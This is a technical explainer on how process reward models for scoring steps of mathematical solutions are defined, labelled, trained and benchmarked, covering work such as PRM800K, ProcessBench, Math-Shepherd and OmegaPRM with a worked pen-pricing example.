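# How process reward models are built and trained

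## What a process reward model is asked to do

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, most often a large language model's solution to a mathematics problem. Developers use the scores to choose among finished solutions, to guide a search while a solution is still incomplete, or to reward a language model during reinforcement learning. The older alternative, the outcome reward model (ORM), gives the whole solution one score and learns only from whether the final answer is right. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school word problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) repeated the comparison on competition problems with far more human labels, and much of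 the later work built on the dataset released with it.

### Policy, prefix and a small example

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Research on PRMs divides this text into larger steps, usually at line breaks, and treats the language model as a *policy*, a rule that takes the problem and the steps so far and produces the next step. The problem together with all steps up to and including a given one is the *prefix*. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) applies the vocabulary of reinforcement learning to this setting, with the prefix as the state and the next step as the action. Because steps are never removed from the prefix, an early mistake stays there and influences whatever follows.

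Suppose that a shop sells pens at $3 each with 25% off, and a customer wants to know the price of twelve. A language model writes:

1. 12 × 3 = 36.
2. The discount is 9.
3. 36 − 9 = 25.
4. The answer is 25.

The right answer is $27, and the error is in step 3. An ORM reads all four lines and outputs a single number, which should be low here but doesn't show where the error is. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), it computes p = ORM(q, x), the probability that solution x to question q ends in the right answer. A PRM computes a separate number p<sub>t</sub> for each step t, given the question and the steps before it. On the pens problem, a good PRM would output something like 0.98, 0.96 and 0.05 for the first three lines. The right output for the fourth line is less obvious because it comes after the error.

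The difference matters because wrong steps don't always lead to wrong answers. Another solution to the same problem might contain the steps 12 × 3 = 35, a quarter of 35 is 8, and 35 − 8 = 27. The first two steps are false, but their errors cancel. An automatic grader that compares final answers marks this solution as correct, and an ORM then learns from that label.

In 2022, the best earlier system that Uesato and colleagues cite made a reasoning error in 14.0% of its right-answer solutions to grade-school problems, compared with 3.4% for their own best system. Such errors have reappeared on harder problems. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained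 a false step. Yeadon and colleagues say this can happen through memorised items, lucky guesses and cancelling errors. The count is small, and it is somewhat uncertain because the lead author had to settle the label himself in 16 of the 24 cases. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes another pattern in a small model trained on outcomes, in which a crucial step or the answer itself appears with no intelligible link to what came before.

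The figures are higher for a related flaw, in which a model reaches the right answer by a shortcut such as numerical search or guess-and-check when the problem calls for a derivation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models did this in 8.2% to 44.1% of their credited answers, depending on the model. An automatic judge flagged the shortcuts, and it agreed with expert labels about 75% of the time. These figures are also not error rates for steps, because every line of a guess-and-check solution can be true. A PRM that looks for false steps could therefore pass such a solution while working as intended.

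### Correctness, value and advantage

The phrase "a score for each step" doesn't specify what the score estimates. The most natural reading is *correctness*, meaning whether the step is true and follows from the earlier ones. But a step can follow and still be false. Step 4 of the pens solution copies the 25 from step 3 faithfully, yet the answer it states is wrong. Uesato and colleagues dealt with this by labelling whether the steps *so far* are correct, which makes every step from the first major mistake onwards incorrect. Lightman and colleagues gave no supervision past the first incorrect step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise uses the position of the first error as the label, on the ground that correctness becomes ambiguous after it.

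A step score can also estimate how likely the solution now is to succeed. This is the *value* of the prefix, the probability that a given policy π reaches the right answer if it continues from there. With p<sub>t</sub> now standing for the prefix that ends in step t:

$$V^{\pi}(p_t) = \Pr\left[\text{final answer is right} \mid \pi \text{ continues from } p_t\right]$$

Or it can estimate how much the step changed that likelihood, which is the *advantage* of the step:

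$$A^{\pi}(s_t) = V^{\pi}(p_t) - V^{\pi}(p_{t-1})$$

Setlur and colleagues write Q for the value after a step and V for the value before it. Adding a step to a prefix is deterministic, so one symbol is enough here. The table below shows how the quantities differ on the pens solution, using invented values for a policy that solves this problem nine times in ten and occasionally corrects its own arithmetic errors.

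| Prefix ends with | Is the step correct? | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | – | 0.90 | – |
| 12 × 3 = 36 | yes | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| The discount is 9 | yes | 0.98 | +0.03 |
| 36 − 9 = 25 | no | 0.10 | −0.88 |
| The answer is 25 | depends on the convention | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Whether a step is correct depends only on the text, while value and advantage also depend on which policy continues the solution. If a stronger policy caught the error in step 3 most of the time, that prefix would have a value of perhaps 0.6, even though the step would still be wrong. Conversely, a step that only restates the question is correct but has an advantage of zero, because it leaves the value unchanged.

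The term "PRM" covers all these kinds of model, which causes confusion. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, would reserve it for models that judge whether the current step is correct, and call anything that predicts future success a value model. Setlur and colleagues object to correctness as the target, at least when the aim is to improve a policy, because a policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to the answer. The line between ORM and value model is also blurred. Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM to predict after every step whether the final answer would be right, so its output halfway through a solution is an estimate of value.

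In theory, the difference matters for reinforcement learning. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that using any policy's advantage as the step reward leads to the same optimal policy as rewarding the final outcome, whereas rewarding the value after each step can lead to a worse one. The pens table gives an intuition for this. The advantages add up to −0.90, which is the outcome (0) minus the starting value (0.90), as they would for any route to a wrong answer. The sum of the values is not fixed in this way, so a solution could raise it by restating the question ten times from a promising prefix.

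### Where the designs differ

The meaning of a score depends first on the labels used in training. Human annotators or a language model acting as judge can mark each step as right or wrong. A cheaper method samples many continuations from a prefix and counts how many end in the right answer. The count can become a *soft label*, a fraction such as 5/8, or a *hard label* of 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues point out that this count estimates value, so a PRM trained on it is partly a value model, whatever its developers call it.

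Designs differ, too, in how the score comes out of the network. A *step classifier* reads the solution and outputs a probability for each step without writing any text. Lightman and colleagues took the probability from a single token predicted at the end of each step, so that one pass over the solution yields every score. Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer that predicts words with a small one that outputs a number. A *generative verifier* first writes an analysis of the step, called a critique, and only then gives a verdict. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe the usual way to turn that verdict into a number, which compares the network's raw outputs q for the words "yes" and "no":

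$$r_t = \frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}} + e^{q_{\text{no}}}}$$

An *implicit PRM* computes the step reward by comparing a language model's log-probabilities with those of a reference model, and has no separate output for the score.

The loss is the quantity that training minimizes. For a label y and a score r, the most common choice is binary cross-entropy, −y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r). Step 3 of the pens solution has the label 0, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30 and a score of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.22. Squared error, (r − y)², gives losses of 0.81 and 0.04 for the same scores, so it penalizes confident mistakes less steeply. A pairwise loss takes two candidate steps, such as "36 − 9 = 27" and "36 − 9 = 25", and pushes the score of the better one above that of the worse, so it doesn't need absolute labels.

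Where a step ends also matters, because splitting at line breaks may cut a calculation in half or leave three deductions in one paragraph with one score. So does the *aggregation rule*, the formula that turns the step scores into one score for the solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each score is the probability that its step is correct given the ones before. Other systems take the lowest score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses both in one experiment, the product for classifiers and the minimum for PRMs whose scores are not probabilities.

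### Best-of-N, a test of answers

*Best-of-N* is both a way to use a verifier and the older way to test one. A policy samples N solutions to each problem, the verifier scores them, and the highest-scoring one counts as the answer. The test result is the share of problems answered correctly. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) used this procedure with outcome-trained verifiers.

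Best-of-N accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline and a ceiling. The usual baseline is majority voting, which picks the most frequent final answer among the N solutions and needs no verifier. The ceiling is the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is right, since a verifier can only choose among those solutions. When Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, majority voting averaged 66.2% over seven benchmarks and the ceiling was 74.7%, so a verifier could improve on voting by at most 8.5 points on average. On the easiest benchmark, the grade-school set GSM8K, the gap was 1.4 points.

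Best-of-N is close to what many users want, but it checks only final answers. If the verifier picks the solution with the cancelling errors, it gets full credit despite the two false steps. The score also depends heavily on the policy that generated the candidates, so scores obtained with different policies are hard to compare.

### ProcessBench, a test of error location

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) directly tests how well a verifier judges steps. Each of its 3,400 cases consists of a problem and a solution split into steps, and the verifier must output the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. Counting starts at 0, so the correct output for the pens solution is 2.

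The problems come from the test sets of GSM8K (400 cases) and three harder collections, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (1,000 cases each). Twelve open models of the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Their line breaks were inconsistent, leaving some solutions in fragments and others in long blocks, so the team had a language model divide every solution again into steps of comparable size. They discarded any solution whose final answer changed during this reformatting. For each collection, they took equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

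Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the first error in each solution. An error could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification that affects the solution's validity. Three annotators checked each solution, and the team added up to two more until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the team dropped the solution. The whole process discarded about 30% of solutions. Annotators worked with the reference solutions because they had become hesitant without them.

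Although half of the 3,400 solutions had a right final answer, 2,221 of them had a wrong step. Among solutions with a right answer, the share with a wrong step was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. All of the solutions come from models of 2024 or earlier, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Still, the rise with difficulty fits the later findings on shortcuts.

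The labels are probably good but not beyond doubt. The first three annotators agreed on fewer than half of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, and the discarded solutions may well have been the hardest. Yeadon and colleagues had the same difficulty in physics, where pairs of annotators in their pilot study named the same first wrong step only 43% of the time.

For the metric, *ProcessBench* takes two accuracies. One is the share of faulty solutions on which the verifier names exactly the right step, and the other is the share of faultless solutions that it passes as faultless. Their harmonic mean is the score, which the literature calls F1 although it does not involve precision and recall in the usual way:

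$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot a_{\text{faulty}} \cdot a_{\text{faultless}}}{a_{\text{faulty}} + a_{\text{faultless}}}$$

A verifier with 40% accuracy on faulty solutions and 90% on faultless ones gets an F1 of 2 × 0.4 × 0.9 / 1.3, or 55.4%, compared with a plain average of 65%. A verifier that never reports an error gets 100% on the faultless solutions but an F1 of 0%. The headline figure is the average of the F1 scores for the four collections.

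A PRM outputs scores, not the index of the first wrong step, so finding that step requires a cut-off. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) follows the simplest convention, which takes the first step scoring below 0.5 as the predicted error. For PRMs with scores on some other scale, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the GSM8K cases, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* does the same with the MATH cases. Both tune the threshold on part of the test set, which makes small differences between such models hard to trust.

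The cut-off also suits one meaning of the score better than the others. The strong policy recovers from "36 − 9 = 25" six times in ten, so a PRM that perfectly estimated value under this policy would give step 3 a score of 0.6. That is above the threshold, so the prediction would miss the error. Estimating value does no harm in best-of-N, because the value of a finished solution is whether its answer is right. This is probably part of why the two tests can rank the same models differently, as Zhang and colleagues found.

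## OpenAI's step classifier trained on human labels

The standard design of a step classifier comes from Lightman and colleagues. Human labellers judge the steps of sampled solutions, and a language model learns to predict their judgement at the end of each step. The score therefore estimates a step's correctness rather than its value.

Uesato and colleagues had built a smaller version about six months earlier. Their annotators read a problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or would have to be undone to reach the right solution. This yielded 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. A 70-billion-parameter model then learned to predict the word "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. When its scores weighted a vote among 96 solutions per problem, 14.1% of the final answers were wrong, compared with 14.8% for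 an ORM, so human step labels seemed to do little to improve final answers. Lightman and colleagues tried again with a stronger model (the base version of GPT-4), harder problems (from MATH) and about eighty times as many step labels.

### What the labellers marked

Lightman and colleagues first fine-tuned the model to write one step per line. Labellers then gave each step a positive, neutral or negative label. According to the paper's appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to check. A positive step also makes progress. Every other step is negative. On the pens problem, "12 × 3 = 36" would be positive, "Each pen costs $3" neutral and "36 − 9 = 25" negative.

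These labels nearly match correctness, but a true statement counts as negative if it is too hard to check. The neutral label is somewhat unclear. The paper's main text reserves it for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading one or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The neutral class may mix these doubtful steps with harmless filler.

Labellers knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues didn't want to bias them towards one way of solving the problem. To qualify for the main phase, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of thirty screening questions. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

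About 5% of the labels come from a first phase, in which labellers judged several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow, partly because solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. In the second phase, labellers received complete solutions and stopped labelling at the first negative step.

### Choosing solutions worth labelling

In the second phase, Lightman and colleagues looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which reach a wrong answer but get a high score from the current PRM, because a classifier learns little from solutions with obvious errors. Unless the automatic grader misjudged the answer, the PRM must have scored at least one step of such a solution incorrectly, and the labeller has to find that step. In each of ten rounds, the team sampled new solutions, sent the highest-scoring wrong ones to labellers and retrained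 the PRM on all the labels so far.

The share of solutions that ended correctly fell from 85.1% in the first phase to 13.2% in the second. But 74.1% of the steps labelled in the second phase were correct, because the early steps of a failed solution are often right.

Repeating the collection without this selection would have required too much human labour, so the team tested the idea on small models, using the finished large PRM in place of human labellers. A small selector model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Each training set was 80% convincing wrong-answer solutions, and the rest were the most convincing of the remaining solutions. From the slopes of the fitted lines, the team estimated that selection with a fixed selector was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform sampling. When the team retrained the selector between rounds, as they had retrained the PRM in the real collection,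 the process became unstable and the resulting models were no better than those trained with a fixed selector.

### Why the labels stop at the first error

After a wrong step, it is no longer clear what a label should mean, as the last line of the pens solution showed. Two careful labellers could disagree about "The answer is 25" without either making a mistake, and the classifier would get opposite targets for the same kind of step. This conflict can't arise before the first error, because whatever follows validly from true steps is also true.

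Uesato and colleagues label each step by whether all steps so far are correct. This also removes the ambiguity, but once one label is negative, all later labels are negative too and add no information.

Lightman and colleagues give more practical reasons for stopping at the first mistake. They wanted a fair comparison with outcome supervision. Both kinds of supervision show that every step of a correct solution is right and that a faulty solution contains a mistake, so the step labels add only the mistake's position. A solution with T steps has T + 1 possible first-error labels, so the pens solution has five, compared with two possible outcome labels. Stopping there also keeps the amount of human labeling work similar, because without an answer key, judging whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake.

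However, the classifier gets practically no training on steps after an error, so its score for "The answer is 25" is an extrapolation. This does little harm when the aim is to find the first error, but it is a serious problem for long chains in which the model goes back and corrects its mistakes.

### The loss, computed on the pens problem

At the last token of each step, the training target is a single token that stands for the label. The rest is ordinary language-model training, in which the network assigns a probability to every possible next token and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. For a question q with steps s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and so on, let y<sub>t</sub> be the label of step t, and let τ be the first negative step, or the last step if there is none. The loss for one solution is then

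$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_t)$$

The table shows this for the pens solution, with invented probabilities.

| Step | Label | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 3 = 36 | positive | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.105 |
| The discount is 9 | positive | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.223 |
| 36 − 9 = 25 | negative | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
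| The answer is 25 | none | – | – | – | – |

The total loss is 0.380, and more than half of it comes from step 2, where the classifier gave a high probability that the step is sound but a lower one that it makes progress. If positive and neutral were a single class, step 2 would add only 0.041. Missing an error would add far more. If the classifier gave "negative" a probability of only 0.10 at step 3, that step alone would again add 2.30.

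One pass through the network is enough for all of this because GPT-type models are *causal*, meaning the computation at each token uses only that token and the ones before it. The output at the end of step 2 is the same as if the solution stopped there. One pass over a solution therefore also provides a training example for each labelled step. Lightman and colleagues note that going from predicting text to classifying steps is a large shift for the network, and that they needed low learning rates to keep training stable.

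### What to do with neutral steps

At test time, the three probabilities must be combined into one score. The neutral probability can be counted as positive, which gives 0.98, 0.96 and 0.05 for the three labelled steps in the pens example, or as negative, which gives 0.90, 0.80 and 0.04. The incorrect third step scores far below the others under both rules. The choice matters more for filler steps. If "Each pen costs $3" gets probabilities of 0.10, 0.88 and 0.02, its score is 0.98 under the first rule and 0.10 under the second. With a cut-off of 0.5, this harmless sentence would be marked as the first error under the second rule.

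Whether neutral counted as positive or negative made little difference in best-of-N. When Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, they solved 78.2% of 500 test problems with neutral as positive and 77.4% with neutral as negative, a difference of four problems. When they took the minimum step score instead, neutral as negative did slightly better, with 77.8% against 77.6%.

The neutral probability can also be used as a separate score. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, trained classifiers on PRM800K and used the sum of the positive and neutral probabilities to measure a step's validity, and the neutral probability alone to measure its redundancy. They measured how well each score separates flawed steps from sound ones using AUC, the chance that a random flawed step gets a worse score than a random sound one (50% is guessing).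 The best AUC was 92.8% for invalid steps but only 72.2% for redundant ones. Xia and colleagues say redundant steps are harder to detect because redundancy itself is ambiguous, which fits the loose definition of the neutral label.

### Three ways to read out a score

Every readout starts from the *hidden state*, the vector h<sub>t</sub> that the network's last layer computes at the delimiter, the token that ends step t. The label-token method of Lightman and colleagues passes this vector through the network's existing output layer, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The method needs no new parameters and runs in standard training code, but it computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary and uses only three of them. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each score takes about 410 million multiplications, which is small compared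 with the roughly 7 billion that a 7-billion-parameter model performs for every token it processes.

A cheaper readout uses only the raw outputs, or *logits*, for two verdict tokens such as "yes" and "no". The formula that Zheng and colleagues give for generative verifiers works at a step delimiter too, and it simplifies to a function of the difference between the two logits:

$$r_t = \sigma(q_{\text{yes}} - q_{\text{no}}) = \sigma\big((w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}) \cdot h_t\big)$$

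Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), each w is the row of weights for one of the two tokens, and the output layer has no bias terms. A difference of 3 gives a score of 0.95. This method can work even on a model without special training, if the model is prompted for a verdict at that point. But it ignores all other tokens. If the network gives "yes" a probability of 2% and "no" 1%, the score is 0.67, even though the network had a 97% chance of writing something else.

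The third method replaces the output layer with a *scalar head*, a small layer that outputs one number. Zhang and colleagues used two linear layers and computed the loss at the last token of each step, with cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones. The difference between two logits is equivalent to a one-layer scalar head whose weights come from the vocabulary, as the last expression in the formula shows. A new head has to learn its weights from the labels, so it is useless before training, and the network can't generate text without its old output layer. The advantage of a new head is that the score doesn't depend on the choice of verdict words. It is hard to say which readout is most accurate, because the systems that use them also differ in their base models and labels.

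None of these methods changes what information is available at the delimiter. If the score were read one token too early, the text would end at "36 − 9 =", without the 25 that makes the step wrong. At the delimiter the step is complete, but its score can't depend on later text. If the pens solution went on with "Check: 12 × 2.25 = 27", the contradiction could lower the score of that line but not the score of step 3. This restriction is useful in search, where the later steps don't exist yet. Some methods avoid it for finished solutions. Zheng and colleagues describe BiPRM, for example, as adding a parallel right-to-left evaluation so that later steps can help assess earlier ones.

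A classifier that scores steps in a single pass also can't work through a calculation in writing. In one problem that Lightman and colleagues show, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the solver must find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts five favourable cases, one per colour, but there are ten, because Bob has two balls of the matching colour to choose from. The PRM accepted the step. The problem statement contained everything needed to find the error, so causal order was not the obstacle.

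### The best-of-1,860 test

The main test used 500 MATH problems that the team had kept out of training. The GPT-4-based generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each, and each verifier picked one. Lightman and colleagues report that the PRM's choice had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse as the number of solutions rose, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it could score too highly.

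This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, as the paper acknowledges, because the ORM was trained on different solutions. Its training set had 100 uniformly sampled solutions per problem, was about ten times as large as PRM800K and lacked PRM800K's bias towards convincing mistakes. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small models on identical solutions and varied only the labels, again using the large PRM as the labeller. They counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave "negative" a probability above 20%, a low threshold chosen because the PRM slightly favoured positive labels. Models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. They did better even when the outcome labels also came from the large PRM, which marked a solution as correct only if every step passed. The advantage therefore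 can't come entirely from outcome labels that reward bad reasoning with a right answer. The rest probably comes from knowing where the error is, although a PRM's labels may also be easier for another PRM to learn than a human's would be.

The same experiment suggests why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference between step and outcome labels. A few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better only as their number grew.

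The absolute figures are now out of date. By 2025, majority voting over eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 87.1% on MATH in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The dataset has remained useful for longer than the model. A PRM trained on PRM800K beat the other open PRMs in the original *ProcessBench* evaluation, and in 2026 *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still found step annotations particularly important for that benchmark.

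## Math-Shepherd and labels from sampled continuations

Human step labels are slow and expensive to collect, especially for hard problems that need skilled annotators. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with a second language model, the *completer*, which continues a partial solution to a final answer. To label a step, a program samples several continuations from that point, compares their answers with the known correct answer and labels the step based on the result. Researchers call these *Monte Carlo labels*, after the technique of estimating a quantity by random sampling. The method needs the correct answer to each problem but no human judgement of any step.

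A separate team, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), independently developed nearly the same method in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* and named it model-induced process supervision (MiPS). They also applied it to short Python programs, where a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests.

### The hard rule and the soft rule

Suppose the completer writes N continuations of a prefix and K of them reach the right answer. The soft and hard labels are then

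$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{K}{N}, \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } K = 0 \end{cases}$$

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) counts each continuation as 1 or 0 and writes the soft label as the mean of these numbers and the hard label as their maximum. The table applies both rules to the pens solution, with eight continuations from each prefix.

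| Prefix ends with | Successes out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label | Is the step correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 3 = 36 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 | yes |
| The discount is 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 36 − 9 = 25 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 | no |
| The answer is 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | depends on the convention |

The hard rule marks the wrong third step as correct because one of the eight continuations corrected the error and reached $27, and the rule requires only one success. A PRM trained on these labels would learn to treat the subtraction as correct and the step that copies its result as the mistake.

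The reason for using the hard rule anyway is that a completer can also fail from a correct prefix because the rest of the problem is difficult. If only one of eight continuations succeeds after a correct opening to an olympiad problem, the soft label is again 0.125, but this time the hard label is correct. One success in eight can come from a repaired mistake or a hard problem, and no rule that uses only the count can distinguish the two. The MiPS team judges that soft labels underestimate steps and hard labels overestimate them.

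### Why the labels change with the completer

The labels depend on the completer, because the fraction K/N estimates value with the completer as the policy. The stronger policy from the earlier example, which recovers from "36 − 9 = 25" six times in ten, would average about five successes out of eight after step 3. The soft label would rise from 0.125 to about 0.6, and the hard label would wrongly be 1 in more than 99.9% of cases. A weak completer can cause the opposite error. If it succeeded only one time in five after the correct step 2, all eight continuations would fail 17% of the time, and the hard rule would then mark that step as wrong.

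Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, found both effects when they used four Qwen and Llama models as completers on the *ProcessBench* solutions. They took the first step with no successes in eight continuations as the predicted error and compared it with the human label. Predictions that came too early were concentrated in problems the completer rarely solved from scratch. For the more capable Qwen models, predictions that came too late were concentrated in problems they usually solved, while for the Llama models they were spread more evenly.

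To make labels from different completers comparable, Ding and colleagues divide the soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole problem and cap the result at 1. This never lowers a label, so it doesn't remove the credit for a repaired mistake. They therefore use the adjusted soft labels from two steps before the predicted error onward, and hard labels for earlier steps. With a success rate of 0.9 on the pens problem, the four labels become 1, 1, 0.14 and 0, which are close to what a human would give. The full method, which also selects the training problems, raised the F1 on *ProcessBench* from 19.9% to 59.1%. *Athena* (2025) addresses the labels' dependence on the completer by keeping only steps on which a weak and a strong completer agree.

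Wang and colleagues found that larger completers gave labels closer to human ones. They tested this on grade-school problems with 2023 models, which probably repaired few mistakes. They also found that a completer did markedly worse when its training data left out the questions it was labelling.

It is less clear how much the dependence matters when a PRM scores solutions by a different policy. The MiPS team trained a verifier on labels from a small PaLM 2 model and used it to choose among a larger one's solutions to grade-school problems. Its choices were right 92.6% of the time, compared with 89.4% for majority voting. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a PRM trained on labels from a Mistral model on competition problems. With 64 candidates, it raised Mistral's accuracy from 29.4% to 41.3%, but raised a stronger DeepSeek model's accuracy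 only from 51.0% to 57.0%. They suspect that the PRM gives low scores to steps from which Mistral fails but the stronger model could succeed. The stronger model also had less room to improve, so the comparison doesn't show how much the dependence matters.

### How uncertain a count out of eight is

Sampling again from the same prefix with the same completer can give a different count. If the continuations are independent and each succeeds with probability V, the count follows a binomial distribution and the standard error of the soft label is

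$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{N}}$$

With N = 8, the standard error is 0.18 when V is 0.5 and 0.11 when V is 0.1 or 0.9. When V is 0.5, the soft label will therefore fall between about 0.15 and 0.85 in most samplings. Because N is under the square root, halving the error takes four times as many continuations, or 32 per step instead of 8. A ten-step solution then needs 320 instead of 80. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) adapts the number, starting with 6 continuations and allowing up to 32.

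The formula is misleading if the observed fraction is used as V. Eight successes out of eight would give an error of zero, yet a prefix with a true value of 0.7 produces eight successes about 6% of the time. Likewise, the rise from seven successes to eight in the pens example is no evidence that step 2 improved the solution. This is a problem for any method that rewards changes in value.

Sampling more continuations makes the soft label a more accurate estimate of a step's value, but it can make the hard label a worse judgement of whether the step is correct. With N continuations, a step of value V gets a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − V)<sup>N</sup>. For the wrong third step, which has a value of 0.10, that probability is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 97% with 32.

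This probably explains a result in *Math-Shepherd*. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps of grade-school solutions by hand and compared their labels with the automatic ones. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 and became less accurate as N grew, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. With a sample this small, the accuracy figure has a margin of error of about five points either way, and the completer was ten times as large as the one that labelled the training set.

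A PRM can also learn from the count itself. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a model to output two numbers for each prefix, the expected success rate μ and a concentration κ that expresses how certain the estimate is. Together they define a Beta distribution over possible values, with α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this distribution gives to the observed count:

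$$L = -\log\left[\binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+\alpha,\; N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha, \beta)}\right]$$

Here B is the Beta function. If the model outputs μ = 0.5 for step 3 of the pens solution and only one of eight continuations succeeds, the loss is 2.20 with κ = 2, which makes all success probabilities from 0 to 1 equally likely. The loss approaches 3.47 as κ grows and the predicted distribution concentrates at 0.5. A second loss term further penalizes large κ when μ differs from the observed fraction.

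Li and colleagues tested this on problems with images, using 16 continuations per prefix. In best-of-16 selection, it improved average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over PRMs trained on the fraction, depending on the base model. Their selection rule also penalized solutions with many uncertain steps, so the gain doesn't come from the training loss alone.

### What Math-Shepherd achieved

Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of several small models, removed duplicates and labelled every step using eight continuations from LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model. The resulting dataset had about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained on the hard labels because these fit ordinary language-model training, with one special token for "has potential" and another for "no potential". They scored each solution by its lowest step score.

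In the main test, each verifier chose among 256 solutions per problem. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Policy | Test | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| LLemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| LLemma-34B | MATH | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
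| DeepSeek-67B | MATH | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

The PRM beat the ORM in every row, by more on MATH than on GSM8K. It also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K when the LLaMA2 model wrote the MATH solutions. This doesn't show that Monte Carlo labels are better than human ones. Wang and colleagues point out that their dataset was four times as large as PRM800K, whose solutions came from GPT-4 and differ from those of the open models.

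Wang and colleagues also used the PRM to reward each step during reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, compared with 81.8% and 31.3% with rewards from an ORM. After this training, however, the PRM was no longer good at choosing among the model's solutions. Its choices were right on 41.1% of the MATH problems, compared with 42.3% for majority voting. They suspect that the original PRM was too weak for the improved model.

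### OmegaPRM and the search for the first error

Labelling every step uses many continuations on steps after the first error, which add little to training. OmegaPRM, the Google DeepMind method in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, searches only for the first error. It takes a solution with a wrong answer and samples eight continuations from the midpoint. If any continuation reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the second half of the solution. Otherwise, it moves to the first half. Repeated halving narrows the error to one step. For a 16-step solution, this takes four tests and 32 continuations, compared with 128 continuations for testing every step.

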